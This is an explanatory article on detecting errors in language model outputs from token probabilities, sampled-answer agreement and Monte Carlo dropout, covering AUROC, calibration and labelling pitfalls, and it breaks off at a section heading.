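# Detecting errors in generative models at inference time with activations, confidence scores and Monte Carlo dropout

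## What an error detector does and how it is scored

Generative models are programs that produce text, images or other material on request. Their wrong outputs look much like their right ones. For example, a sentence with a false date can read as smoothly as one with a true date. An error detector is any procedure that estimates how likely each output is to be wrong, without access to the right answer, and returns the estimate as a number.

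Some detectors use a search engine or a second model to check the output. Others use only what the generative model computes as it runs. Researchers have looked for signs of error in the probabilities the model gave its own words, in how its behaviour changes when they switch off random parts of it (Monte Carlo dropout), and in the numbers inside its layers (activations).

### How a language model produces text

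A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token, mixing in information from the tokens before it. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations, and the vector for one token at one layer is also called a hidden state. A single answer produces a grid of vectors, one for each combination of layer and token.

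After its last layer, the model converts the latest token's vector into one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the total. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Connecticut is" and the vocabulary holds only three tokens, "Hartford" with a score of 4, "New" with 2 and "Bridgeport" with 1. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

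A decoding rule then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "Bridgeport" would come up about once in 24 tries. The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) separates the token distributions from the decoding rule that turns them into an output, because identical distributions can yield different texts.

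The probability of a complete output y given an input x is the product of the steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

The probability of each token depends on the tokens already chosen, so an early error becomes part of the input for every later token. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) warn in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* that errors can grow as generation continues. No step in this process checks whether a claim is true.

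### The task, and what a detector may look at

Call the input x and the output y. Attached to them is a hidden label, right or wrong. A detector computes a score s(x, y), higher for more suspect outputs, and whoever runs the system picks a threshold and flags every output that scores above it. (Where to put the threshold depends on how common errors are and what they cost, which is a separate problem.)

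To test a detector, researchers need outputs already labelled as correct or wrong. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, start from questions with known answers, let the model answer freely, and compare each answer with the reference. The labels apply only to that model's answers, so a different model needs a new set. Even studies that use the same questions can label answers by different rules. Orgad and colleagues exclude all refusals to answer because they consider these easy to recognise, whereas *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of several well-known detectors, counts a refusal as a hallucination.

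Detection "at inference time" happens while the trained model is in use. A "post-hoc" detector does not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Ou and colleagues define "post-hoc" more narrowly and classify a method as fine-tuning if it trains even a small classifier beside a frozen model.

The signals a detector can use also depend on how much access the model's owner gives. With only the text, a detector can repeat the question and compare the answers, or prompt the model to state its confidence. Confidence scores computed from token probabilities require an interface that returns those probabilities. Dropout and activations require full access to the model's internals, which in practice means having the weights and a machine to run them on. Ou and colleagues use only two levels of access, black-box and white-box, and classify token probabilities as white-box. Three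 levels fit practice better, since a company can return probabilities through an interface and keep everything else private.

### Errors, hallucinations, uncertain outputs and unusual inputs

These four terms mean different things, although people often use them interchangeably. What one term describes can occur without the other three, and a detector built for one may be poor at detecting another.

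*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose training data ended in September 2023. A user asks when the latest Summer Olympics took place, and the model answers with the Tokyo Games of 2021. By late 2024 this answer is an error, because Paris had hosted the Games that summer, but it is not a hallucination under the paper's definition, because it agrees with the training data. The question is ordinary, and the model may well give its answer a very high probability.

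Researchers on summarisation count any statement that the source document does not support as a hallucination, even if it is true, as Liu, Gangal and colleagues recount in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025). For example, if a summary of an article about a company's earnings correctly and with high confidence names the city where the company has its head office, but the article never mentions that city, the summary contains a hallucination.

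Definitions of hallucination conflict. Liu and colleagues describe a model that is given the text "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London", is asked where Holmes lives, and answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher on general question answering might call it correct. Orgad and colleagues count every kind of error as a hallucination, which would include the Tokyo answer, and cite a survey that found 31 different frameworks for the concept. Liu and colleagues propose that every benchmark should state what it takes as the truth, what part of that the model has access to, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Without that information, a claim that a method detects 80% of hallucinations is nearly impossible to interpret.

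An uncertain output can still be correct. A model asked to name a city in France may spread its probability over Lyon, Nice, Lille and a dozen others, all of them right. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) points out that a model can have the answer and still spread its probability over several valid responses, because the question is open-ended or the answer can be phrased in many ways.

Finally, an unusual, or "out-of-distribution", input is one that differs from the training data. Ren and colleagues gave articles from CNN and the Daily Mail to a summariser trained on BBC articles. It summarised some CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted", which is an error. A CNN article that the model summarises well is just as unusual, but its summary is not an error. The model's confidence also doesn't reliably show which inputs are unusual. Perplexity, a measure of uncertainty calculated from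 the token probabilities, was lower on the CNN and Daily Mail articles than on the BBC ones, so by that measure the model was more confident on articles from the unfamiliar publishers.

Research on image classifiers has run into the same confusion. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) argues that the usual setup for detecting unusual inputs departs from the stated purpose of catching a classifier's failures. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) finds that methods for detecting unusual inputs are poorly suited to finding errors. The two problems share tools, and a deployed system faces both at once, but according to *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026), current metrics mostly treat them separately.

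### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

The French cities example points to a distinction used throughout the field. Data uncertainty (also "aleatoric") exists because several outcomes are possible or acceptable, while model uncertainty (also "epistemic") exists because the model has learned too little. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by asking whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give 50% to each option in both cases. They could look the word up in a dictionary, but no amount of study would tell them how the coin will land.

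An error detector benefits from separating harmless doubt about which French city to name from doubt about the meaning of "kichwa", which is a reason to distrust the answer. A single probability isn't enough to distinguish them, because both show up as 50%.

The usual way to separate them is to compare the predictions of several plausible versions of the model using entropy, which measures how widely a distribution spreads over its options. An even split between two options has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The data uncertainty is the average entropy of the individual versions' predictions, and the model uncertainty is the total minus the data uncertainty. For the coin, every version gives each side a probability of 50%, so the total and the data uncertainty are both 1 bit and the model uncertainty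 is 0. For the Swahili word, suppose half the versions give "head" a probability of 100% and the other half give "tail" a probability of 100%. The averaged prediction is again an even split, so the total is 1 bit, but each version's own prediction has an entropy of 0, so all of the uncertainty is model uncertainty.

Model uncertainty and data uncertainty are distinct in theory, but *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) shows that experts disagree even about a simple case, in which a learner has narrowed the plausible models to two that contradict each other. If model uncertainty means disagreement between plausible models, it is at its maximum here. If it means the number of models that remain plausible, there is almost none left. The paper also cites experiments in which estimates of the two uncertainties had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so in practice both rank largely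 the same inputs as most uncertain. A method that claims to isolate model uncertainty should therefore have to show that its estimate behaves differently from total uncertainty.

Even perfectly separating the two kinds of uncertainty would leave some errors undetected. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier work in linking uncertainty only to confabulations, a subset of hallucinations. A model that has firmly learned something false may show little uncertainty of either kind.

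### Scoring a detector

The standard score for a detector is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right answer. Guessing yields 0.5, and ranking every wrong answer above every right one yields 1.

One can compute it by counting pairs. Suppose a model gives five answers, two wrong and three right. The detector gives the wrong ones suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and the right ones 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Two wrong answers times three right answers makes six pairs. The 0.9 beats all three right answers. The 0.4 beats 0.3 and 0.1 but loses to 0.5. Five of the six pairs are in the correct order, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. (A tie would count as half a pair.)

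AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score gives 0.45 and 0.2 for the wrong answers and 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05 for the right ones. The same five pairs are ordered correctly, so AUROC is still 0.83.

Halving the scores does change calibration, the agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. If the scores are meant as probabilities of error, about 30% of all answers with a score of 0.3 should be wrong. The original five scores average 0.44, which roughly matches the error rate of 0.40 (two wrong answers in five). After halving, the scores average 0.22 and the error rate is still 0.40, so the detector now understates the error rate by almost half. Five answers are far too few to establish calibration, which has to hold at every level of the score and not just on average. A detector needs calibration if its scores are shown to users as probabilities, such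 as "there is a 20% chance this is wrong", but not if they are only used to sort answers for a human checker.

A risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate among the answers a system keeps changes as it withholds the most suspect ones. In the example, keeping all five answers gives an error rate of 40%, and withholding the one with a score of 0.9 lowers it to 25%. The curve also depends on the accuracy of the underlying model. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) warns that one detector can therefore look better than an equally good one because its model is more accurate.

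### Where the labels come from

All of these scores require knowing which answers were wrong. This is easy to determine for some tasks, such as programming, where the code passes or fails its tests. It is harder for free text, and most studies of detectors use free-text answers to quiz-like questions.

The method that takes the least computation is to compare the answer's text with a reference answer. Exact match counts an answer as correct only if it repeats the reference word for word. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order, and BLEU counts the short runs of words they have in common. For these two scores, researchers choose a cut-off, often 0.3 or 0.5, above which an answer counts as correct. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that word overlap often fails to show that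 two answers mean the same thing. Ielanskyi and colleagues also found that the standard BLEU code returns zero whenever either answer is shorter than four words, while most reference answers in the common datasets have only one or two, so a correct one-word answer such as "Hartford" scores zero.

Human ratings are the standard for judging other scoring methods, but they are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers increasingly use a second language model as judge. It receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, collected four human ratings for each of 450 randomly chosen answers and compared seven automatic methods with them. Model-based judges agreed best with the humans. *The Illusion of Progress*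 reports a larger gap, with an agreement score of 0.72 for a model judge and 0.14 for ROUGE. However, its 200 answers deliberately included many on which the two methods conflicted, and ROUGE would score higher on an ordinary mix.

How much harm do wrong labels do? That depends on whether the mistakes have anything to do with the detector. If a labeller flips labels at random with probability p, and right and wrong answers are equally common, Ielanskyi and colleagues show that the measured AUROC is

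AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

With 10% of labels flipped, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 has a measured AUROC of 0.82, and one with a true AUROC of 0.80 has a measured AUROC of 0.74. Both scores move towards 0.5, but the better detector still ranks higher. The drop is larger when errors are rare. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, randomly flipping 10% of the labels leaves 90 wrong answers labelled "wrong" and adds 90 right answers with that label, so half the supposed errors are correct answers. By the more general formula in Santilli and colleagues' paper, the detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 would then have a measured AUROC of about 0.70.

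Labelling errors that correlate with the detector's scores are a bigger problem, because they change which detector ranks highest. The clearest example is length. The common version of ROUGE-L penalises extra words, so it may mark a correct answer wrong when the answer is inside a long sentence. A detector that uses the probability of the whole sequence also penalises length, because each additional token multiplies that probability by a number below 1. The detector is then credited for flagging a correct answer, which raises its AUROC. Santilli and colleagues tested this with a mock detector that only counted tokens. It was competitive with real methods under word-overlap labels but ranked last under labels from model judges.

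The choice of labelling method can change published scores substantially. In *The Illusion of Progress*, perplexity detected Mistral-7B's errors on one set of search questions with an AUROC of 0.852 when ROUGE supplied the labels, and 0.584 when a model judge did. The paper reports this as a drop of 45.9%, which divides the difference by the lower figure; relative to the ROUGE score, the drop is 31%. Switching to the judge can also raise the AUROC, as it did for perplexity with a Llama model on trivia questions, from 0.733 to 0.789.

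Researchers can favour a detector, deliberately or not, through their choice of labelling method. When Ielanskyi and colleagues chose the labelling method that most favoured perplexity, it ranked among the top three detectors in 44% of cases, compared with 12.5% under their reference labels. Older results that depend on word overlap therefore deserve less weight, especially when the winning detector is sensitive to length.

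If the same model serves as the judge and as part of the detector, its mistakes may affect both the correctness labels and the detector's scores. A judge's labels also vary with the prompt, the choice of model and chance. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the measured AUROC could have a standard deviation of up to 0.04 with a single judge, and that averaging over four judges roughly halved it. A 0.02 difference between two detectors is well within that noise if only one judge was used.

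## Confidence scores from token probabilities

As a language model writes an answer, it computes a probability for each token it chooses and for every alternative. A confidence score reduces these probabilities to one number. It needs no further runs of the model, no training and no labelled examples, so it takes almost no extra work. Papers proposing new detectors usually have to show an improvement over it.

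### How to compute the scores

Let p₁, p₂, …, pₙ be the probabilities that the model gave the n tokens of its output. Their product, the probability of the whole output, shrinks with every token, however ordinary: a hundred tokens at 0.99 each come to only 0.37. To compare outputs of different lengths, researchers average the logarithms instead, which gives the sequence log-probability:

(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

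The sequence log-probability is 0 when every token had a probability of 1, and negative otherwise. With natural logarithms, raising e to the power of the sequence log-probability gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is easier to read because it lies between 0 and 1. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean. All three rank a set of outputs in the same order, from most to least suspect, so they have the same AUROC.

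The minimum token probability is simply the smallest of p₁, …, pₙ. It depends on the least likely token and ignores the rest.

Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, proposed measuring how unevenly the probabilities are distributed, using the standard deviation of the token log-probabilities:

√( mean of (log p)² − (mean of log p)² )

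They give the example of two translations, one with word probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 and the other with 0.5 and 0.5. Both average 0.5, but only the first contains a word that the model rated as very unlikely. (Averaging the logarithms already separates these two, with geometric means of 0.30 and 0.50. Other pairs of outputs can share a geometric mean and still differ in this way.)

Entropy and the margin also take account of the tokens that the model did not choose. If q(v) is the probability of vocabulary token v at some step, the entropy at that step is

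−Σ q(v) · log₂ q(v)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The mean entropy is the average over all n steps. The margin at a step is the log-probability of the most probable token minus that of the runner-up. Softmax divides every exponential by the same total, which cancels out, so the margin equals the gap between the two raw scores. For "The capital of Connecticut is", where "Hartford" had a score of 4 and "New" a score of 2, the margin is 2 and the entropy is about 0.76 bits. Both stay the same if sampling happens to draw "Bridgeport", while the log-probability of the chosen token drops from −0.17 to −3.17. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, extend the margin to lower-ranked tokens, and most of their results use the gap between the first token and the twentieth.

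### What averaging hides

Suppose a model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney", with token probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.99, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.35. The capital is Canberra, and only the wrong word, "Sydney", has a low probability, but the geometric mean is still about 0.83. If the model continues with twelve more tokens at 0.99 each, the geometric mean rises to about 0.93.

The table gives all the scores for both versions. For entropy and the margin, we assume that the alternatives to "Sydney" were "Canberra" at 0.30, "Melbourne" at 0.20 and "Perth" at 0.15, and that every other step had a single alternative.

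| Score | 6 tokens | 18 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the probabilities | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Sequence log-probability | −0.19 | −0.07 |
| Geometric mean | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Minimum token probability | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Mean entropy (bits) | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Standard deviation of log-probabilities | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Mean margin | 3.6 | 4.2 |

Every averaged score makes the longer sentence look safer, although it contains the same false claim. Grammar and the wording of the question determine most tokens in an ordinary sentence, and these outweigh the token that makes the claim true or false. Averaging can also rank a correct sentence below a false one. A correct sentence with six tokens at 0.80 each has a geometric mean of 0.80, which is slightly worse than that of the sentence about Sydney, even though its minimum token probability is much higher.

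The minimum has a different weakness, because any unlikely word can lower it, even a harmless one. If "large" and "big" fit a sentence equally well, neither can have more than half the probability. Long texts contain many such choices, so their minimum is usually low whether or not they contain an error.

Certainty also depends on the kind of token. Zhou and colleagues examined responses from five reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Punctuation, mathematical symbols and digits had higher average certainty than ordinary words in every model and by all four measures they tried. A response full of formulas can therefore get a higher average than one in plain prose, regardless of which is correct. When a word consisted of several tokens, the later ones had higher certainty than the first, probably because the first token narrows down the word. Leaving out these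 later tokens did not reliably improve the scores.

One remedy is to score only the tokens that state the answer. Another is to keep the whole sequence of values instead of averaging them. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) trains small classifiers on how uncertainty changes during the reasoning, and reports AUROC up to 59% higher than that of Self-Certainty, an averaged token score. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since only the classifiers learn from labelled answers.

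### Does a low probability mean an error?

A low token probability should indicate a likely error because of how models learn. Training on a large body of text teaches a model to give high probabilities to the words that usually come next. When the text covers a fact well, the right answer usually comes next, so it gets most of the probability. If the fact hardly appears in the text, several candidates share the probability, and whichever one the model produces is likely to be wrong.

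This argument depends on three assumptions, none of which always holds. The first is that the low probability comes from competing answers and not just from different ways to phrase one answer. The second is that likely text is usually true. The third is that the probabilities remain meaningful after later stages of training.

The probability of an answer depends partly on its phrasing. Suppose a model divides its probability among four answers to the question about Australia's capital: "Canberra" (0.30), "It's Canberra" (0.25), "The capital is Canberra" (0.25) and "Sydney" (0.20). The most probable answer has only 0.30, which suggests that the model is guessing, but the three answers that name Canberra total 0.80. Longer answers can be phrased in more ways, so their probability can be split further.

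This is one reason the probability of an output is a poor estimate of the chance that it is correct. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) tested this estimate with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and always giving 50% scores 0.25. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the output's probability scored worse than that for six of seven models, between 0.31 and 0.35. The probability may still rank correct answers above wrong ones.

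Adding up the probabilities of all the phrasings of an answer might give a more trustworthy confidence score. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) presents a theory predicting that ordinary pretraining calibrates a model over meanings, on questions like those in its training data, if the model can predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed over meanings. Written reasoning can break this condition, because the answer then depends on steps the model has not produced yet.

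The assumption that likely text is true fails for common mistakes. If enough of the training text says Sydney is the capital of Australia, the model may give "Sydney" a probability of 0.9, and no token score will flag the error. Facts that have changed since training cause the same problem, as with the model that named the Tokyo Olympics as the latest. True statements can also be improbable, for instance if they contain a rare surname. Fomicheva and colleagues add that softmax probabilities tend to be too high, and that a model can give a high probability to a prediction far from anything in its training data.

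### What later training does to the probabilities

Pretraining pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its data, because probabilities that are too high or too low make its next-token predictions less accurate. Developers then train the model further on human ratings or automatic checks, which reward something other than matching those frequencies. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* finds no theoretical reason to expect calibration after such training, although the theory doesn't rule it out.

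The standard recipe for reasoning models is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more probable. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B in this way and tested it on competition mathematics, with eight attempts per problem. Its mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Almost every solution, right or wrong, ended up with nearly the same high score. (The paper defines confidence as the product of the token probabilities, but over a full solution that would normally be close to zero. The figures probably refer to a version that corrects for length.)

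A reward for correct answers could have this effect because the expected reward is the total probability of all correct solutions, so the model gains nothing by spreading probability over several of them. Any mixture of correct solutions earns the same reward, so the reward allows the model to collapse onto one solution but does not force it to, although Ma and colleagues argue that putting all the probability on one correct solution is the best strategy. A model that has learned to concentrate its probability may also do so on new problems, including those it gets wrong.

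Calibration can improve by one measure and worsen by another. Expected calibration error sorts outputs into groups by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. If a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.90 and its accuracy rises from 50% to 85%, this error falls from 0.40 to 0.05. However, the confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so AUROC stays at 0.5. Ma and colleagues therefore also calculated the error using only the groups in which confidence exceeded accuracy. This error grew from 0.312 to 0.362 during training.

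*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) compared ordinary and reasoning versions of models with the same architecture and size. Reasoning raised precision by 78.2% and reduced calibration error by 60.8%, but it lowered AUROC by 23.3%. The rise in precision statistically accounted for the better calibration, and reasoning itself had no significant further effect. The drop in AUROC matters more for error detection, because it means the reasoning models' confidence scores were worse at distinguishing mistaken outputs from correct ones.

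Developers can train models directly for calibration. Ma and colleagues have the model write a confidence score after its solution and reward that score separately from the solution. Calibration error for Qwen3-8B fell from 0.435 to 0.128, and accuracy matched that of ordinary reinforcement learning. This method improves the calibration of the written score, but it may not help a detector that uses the token probabilities of the solution.

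### Agreement, semantic entropy and stated confidence

Three other signals are easy to confuse with token scores because they also come from the model's own behaviour and papers often compare them under the heading "uncertainty".

Agreement among sampled answers can be measured from text alone, by asking the model the same question several times with sampling switched on and checking whether the answers match. The model looks reliable on a question if nine of ten answers name Canberra, but not if they name five different cities. Each additional answer requires another generation, and the check misses a mistake that the model keeps repeating.

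Semantic entropy combines the agreement between sampled answers with their probabilities. It groups answers that mean the same, adds up the probability in each group, and calculates the entropy over the groups. In the example with four phrasings, the entropy over the individual answers is 1.99 bits. Grouping the three that name Canberra leaves two groups, with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20. The entropy over these groups is 0.72 bits, which reflects uncertainty about the city but not about the phrasing.

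The grouping usually relies on a second, smaller model that judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Cao and colleagues run it in both directions, because "It's in Australia" follows from "It's in Canberra" but not the other way round. They compare each new answer with the first member of every existing group, and start a new group if none fits. Mistakes by the second model cause errors in the entropy.

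Stated confidence is the model's written response, such as "90%", when a user asks how sure it is of an answer. In a variant called P(True), the user shows the model its own answer and asks whether that answer is true, and the score is the probability of the token "True". This is the probability of a verdict on the answer rather than of the answer's own words, so a correct but clumsily phrased answer can have a low sequence log-probability and a high P(True).

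How well P(True) works depends heavily on the model. Cao and colleagues tested seven models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the AUROC of P(True) ranged from 0.74 to 0.89 on TriviaQA and from 0.61 to 0.80 on Natural Questions. They improved on this by sampling eight more answers, grouping them by meaning, and presenting the groups to the model as options in a multiple-choice question, along with "None of the above". The probability of the chosen option had an AUROC of at least 0.92 on TriviaQA and 0.82 on Natural Questions for every model.

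Models can also be overconfident when they write their confidence as a percentage. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that reasoning models start out stating a narrow range of confidences, which gives reinforcement learning little variation to use, so it first trains them to use a wider range. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) instead reserves two special tokens, calculates confidence from their relative probability, and trains that number to predict whether the answer is right.

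### A benchmark of 21 methods

Ou and colleagues compared these signals in June 2026, testing 21 methods on TriviaQA, GSM8K (school-level arithmetic word problems) and HumanEval (164 programming tasks checked by unit tests). The models were Qwen3 (1.7 and 4 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion) and the much larger DeepSeek-V3. The four smaller models answered in two ways, directly and after writing out their reasoning. The researchers used DeepSeek-V3 through an interface and tested it only with methods that need only text, so there are no token scores for it.

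The table shows AUROC averaged over the four smaller models. "Deg", one of the two methods with the best overall rank, measures agreement by averaging how much pairs of sampled answers differ in meaning.

| Task | Form of answer | Output probability | Perplexity | Deg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | direct | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| TriviaQA | with reasoning | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| GSM8K | direct | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
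| GSM8K | with reasoning | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| HumanEval | direct | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| HumanEval | with reasoning | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

Mean entropy scored within 0.05 of perplexity on trivia and arithmetic. The benchmark does not clearly test the minimum token probability. It includes a score labelled "MaxTokProb" in the tables and "MaxTokEnt" in the text, which often performed about as well as guessing.

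On average, agreement clearly leads on trivia and on arithmetic with reasoning, but results differ widely between models. For direct answers to trivia questions, the output probability scored 0.85 with the larger Qwen3 model, against 0.76 for Deg. With the larger Llama model, the output probability scored 0.60, against 0.84 for Deg. P(True) varied even more, from 0.86 with that Qwen3 model to 0.49 with that Llama model. Someone who had tested only Qwen3-4B might reasonably have concluded that sampling was not worth the extra computation.

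When Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning before answering trivia questions, Deg rose from 0.76 to 0.88, while the output probability fell from 0.85 to 0.65. Ou and colleagues suggest that reasoning varies in length and style, which adds noise to any score calculated from tokens. This is the same problem as with the harbour phrase, but with hundreds of tokens around a short answer.

Three rows of the table provide little evidence about any method. On GSM8K with direct answers, the small models were nearly always wrong. Qwen3-1.7B averaged only about 2% accuracy, even as the most suspect answers were removed in stages, so the detectors had almost no correct answers to find. HumanEval has only 164 tasks, so its figures are typically uncertain by about ±0.05, which is more than most differences between methods.

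It is also unclear whether agreement scores keep their lead with stronger models. With DeepSeek-V3, Deg had an AUROC of 0.68 on GSM8K but only 0.57 on TriviaQA, well below its results with the small models. A stronger model may give the same answer every time, right or wrong, which leaves little disagreement to measure. The benchmark has no token scores for DeepSeek-V3, so we can't tell whether they would have done better.

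### Hard questions and wrong answers

A confidence score can also get a good AUROC by separating easy questions from hard ones, even if it can't separate right from wrong answers to the same question. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with two questions and ten responses to each. On the easy question, nine responses are right, and all ten get a confidence of 1. On the hard question, one response is right, and all ten get a confidence of 0. AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty responses, but 0.5 within each question, because every response to the same question has the same score.

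Their experiments with reasoning models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science gave similar results. The gap between the first- and twentieth-ranked tokens, averaged over each response, had an AUROC of about 0.80 when they pooled all questions. Among responses to the same question, its AUROC was 0.62, while entropy and the probability of the top token each had an AUROC of 0.53. About 99% of the pairs in the pooled figure compare responses to different questions, so it is almost no guide to how well the gap distinguishes between two answers to the same question.

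The pooled figure is the relevant one for a system that gives one answer per question, because it is useful to know which questions are hard. But that figure depends on the mix of questions. When Zhou and colleagues kept only questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, the score's ability to rank questions by difficulty fell from 0.74 to 0.67. A detector tested on a mixture of easy and hard questions may therefore perform worse on a set of uniformly hard ones.

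Choosing among several answers to one question depends on the weaker signal, whether a particular attempt is correct, which Zhou and colleagues found mostly near the end of a response. The first part of the reasoning revealed much about the question's difficulty but almost nothing about whether that attempt would succeed. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) points out that shorter chains of reasoning are more often correct, so even a confidence score taken near the end could do well merely by tracking length. The paper checks for this by fitting a line that predicts the score from chain length, then calculating AUROC from the residuals.

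## How Monte Carlo dropout measures uncertainty

Token probabilities come from a single set of weights, so they can't show whether another set that fits the training data equally well would give a different answer. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units to make many slightly different versions of the network, runs the same input through each, and measures how much the results differ. A well-learned answer should change less than a guess when some units are off.

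### Dropout in training

Geoffrey Hinton's research group introduced dropout in 2012 to reduce overfitting, in which a network memorises chance details of its training data and then does worse on new inputs. For each training example, the software draws a new mask, which is a random 0 or 1 for every unit (a single number in a layer's vector), and multiplies each unit by its value in the mask. At a dropout rate of 0.1, each unit has a 10% chance of getting a 0. Because any unit may be missing, the network can't depend on a few that always work together.

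Masks also reduce the average signal, so the software usually divides the surviving outputs by 1 − r, where r is the dropout rate. Suppose an output is the sum of four units' contributions, each equal to 1. With r = 0.5, each contribution becomes either 0 or 2, so the output ranges from 0 to 8 and averages 4. Developers normally switch dropout off after training, and the output is then always 4.

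Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on. ("Monte Carlo" is the general name for estimating something by random sampling.) Across masks, the output in this example has a standard deviation of 2. Another input might produce contributions of 5, −3, 4 and −2. These also add up to 4, but the standard deviation is 7.3, because the large numbers cancel out only when all four units are present. The variance in this simple case is

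r / (1 − r) × (sum of the squared contributions)

so it depends on the dropout rate and on the size of the contributions. Deep networks have no such simple formula, but for a given input the rate and the weights still determine the spread.

### Gal and Ghahramani's argument

In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) used Bayesian statistics to connect the spread of a model's outputs under dropout to what the model has failed to learn. Without that connection, a wide spread could have nothing to do with gaps in the model's learning.

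Ordinary training produces one set of weights, ω. A Bayesian approach gives every possible set a probability. It starts with a prior distribution, p(ω), which describes the weights that are plausible before training, and updates it with the training data D by Bayes' rule:

p(ω | D) = p(D | ω) · p(ω) / p(D)

The result is the posterior distribution, which favours weights that explain the data well. The prediction for a new input x averages over all possible networks, weighted by the posterior:

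p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, ω) · p(ω | D) dω

The plausible networks agree if the data determine the answer but can disagree otherwise, and this disagreement is the model uncertainty. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a network with millions of weights.

Variational inference, a standard workaround, replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(ω) and adjusts q to bring it as close to the posterior as its form allows. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. Gal and Ghahramani let dropout define q. Each layer has a stored matrix of weights M and a random mask z, and the network uses

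W = M · diag(z)

which sets every column of M that belongs to a dropped unit to zero. A layer with 1,000 units has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible masks, so q covers a vast number of networks, although all of them reuse the numbers in M.

Substituting Bayes' rule into the KL divergence gives

KL(q ‖ posterior) = −∫ q(ω) · log p(D | ω) dω + KL(q ‖ prior) + log p(D)

log p(D) does not depend on M, which leaves two terms to minimise. The integral term measures how badly the masked networks fit the training data on average. Dropout training already gives an unbiased estimate of this term by using one random mask per training example. The other term penalises differences between q and the prior. With a Gaussian prior centred on zero, it is approximately a penalty on the squared entries of M, known as weight decay, which developers often add anyway. Training a network with dropout and a suitable amount of weight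 decay therefore approximately fits q to the posterior.

For predictions, q replaces the posterior, and an average over T random masks replaces the integral:

p(y | x, D) ≈ [p(y | x, ω₁) + … + p(y | x, ω_T)] / T

If the output is a number, the total uncertainty is its variance across the passes plus a constant for the noise in the data. The trained network doesn't change.

### What is proved and what is approximated

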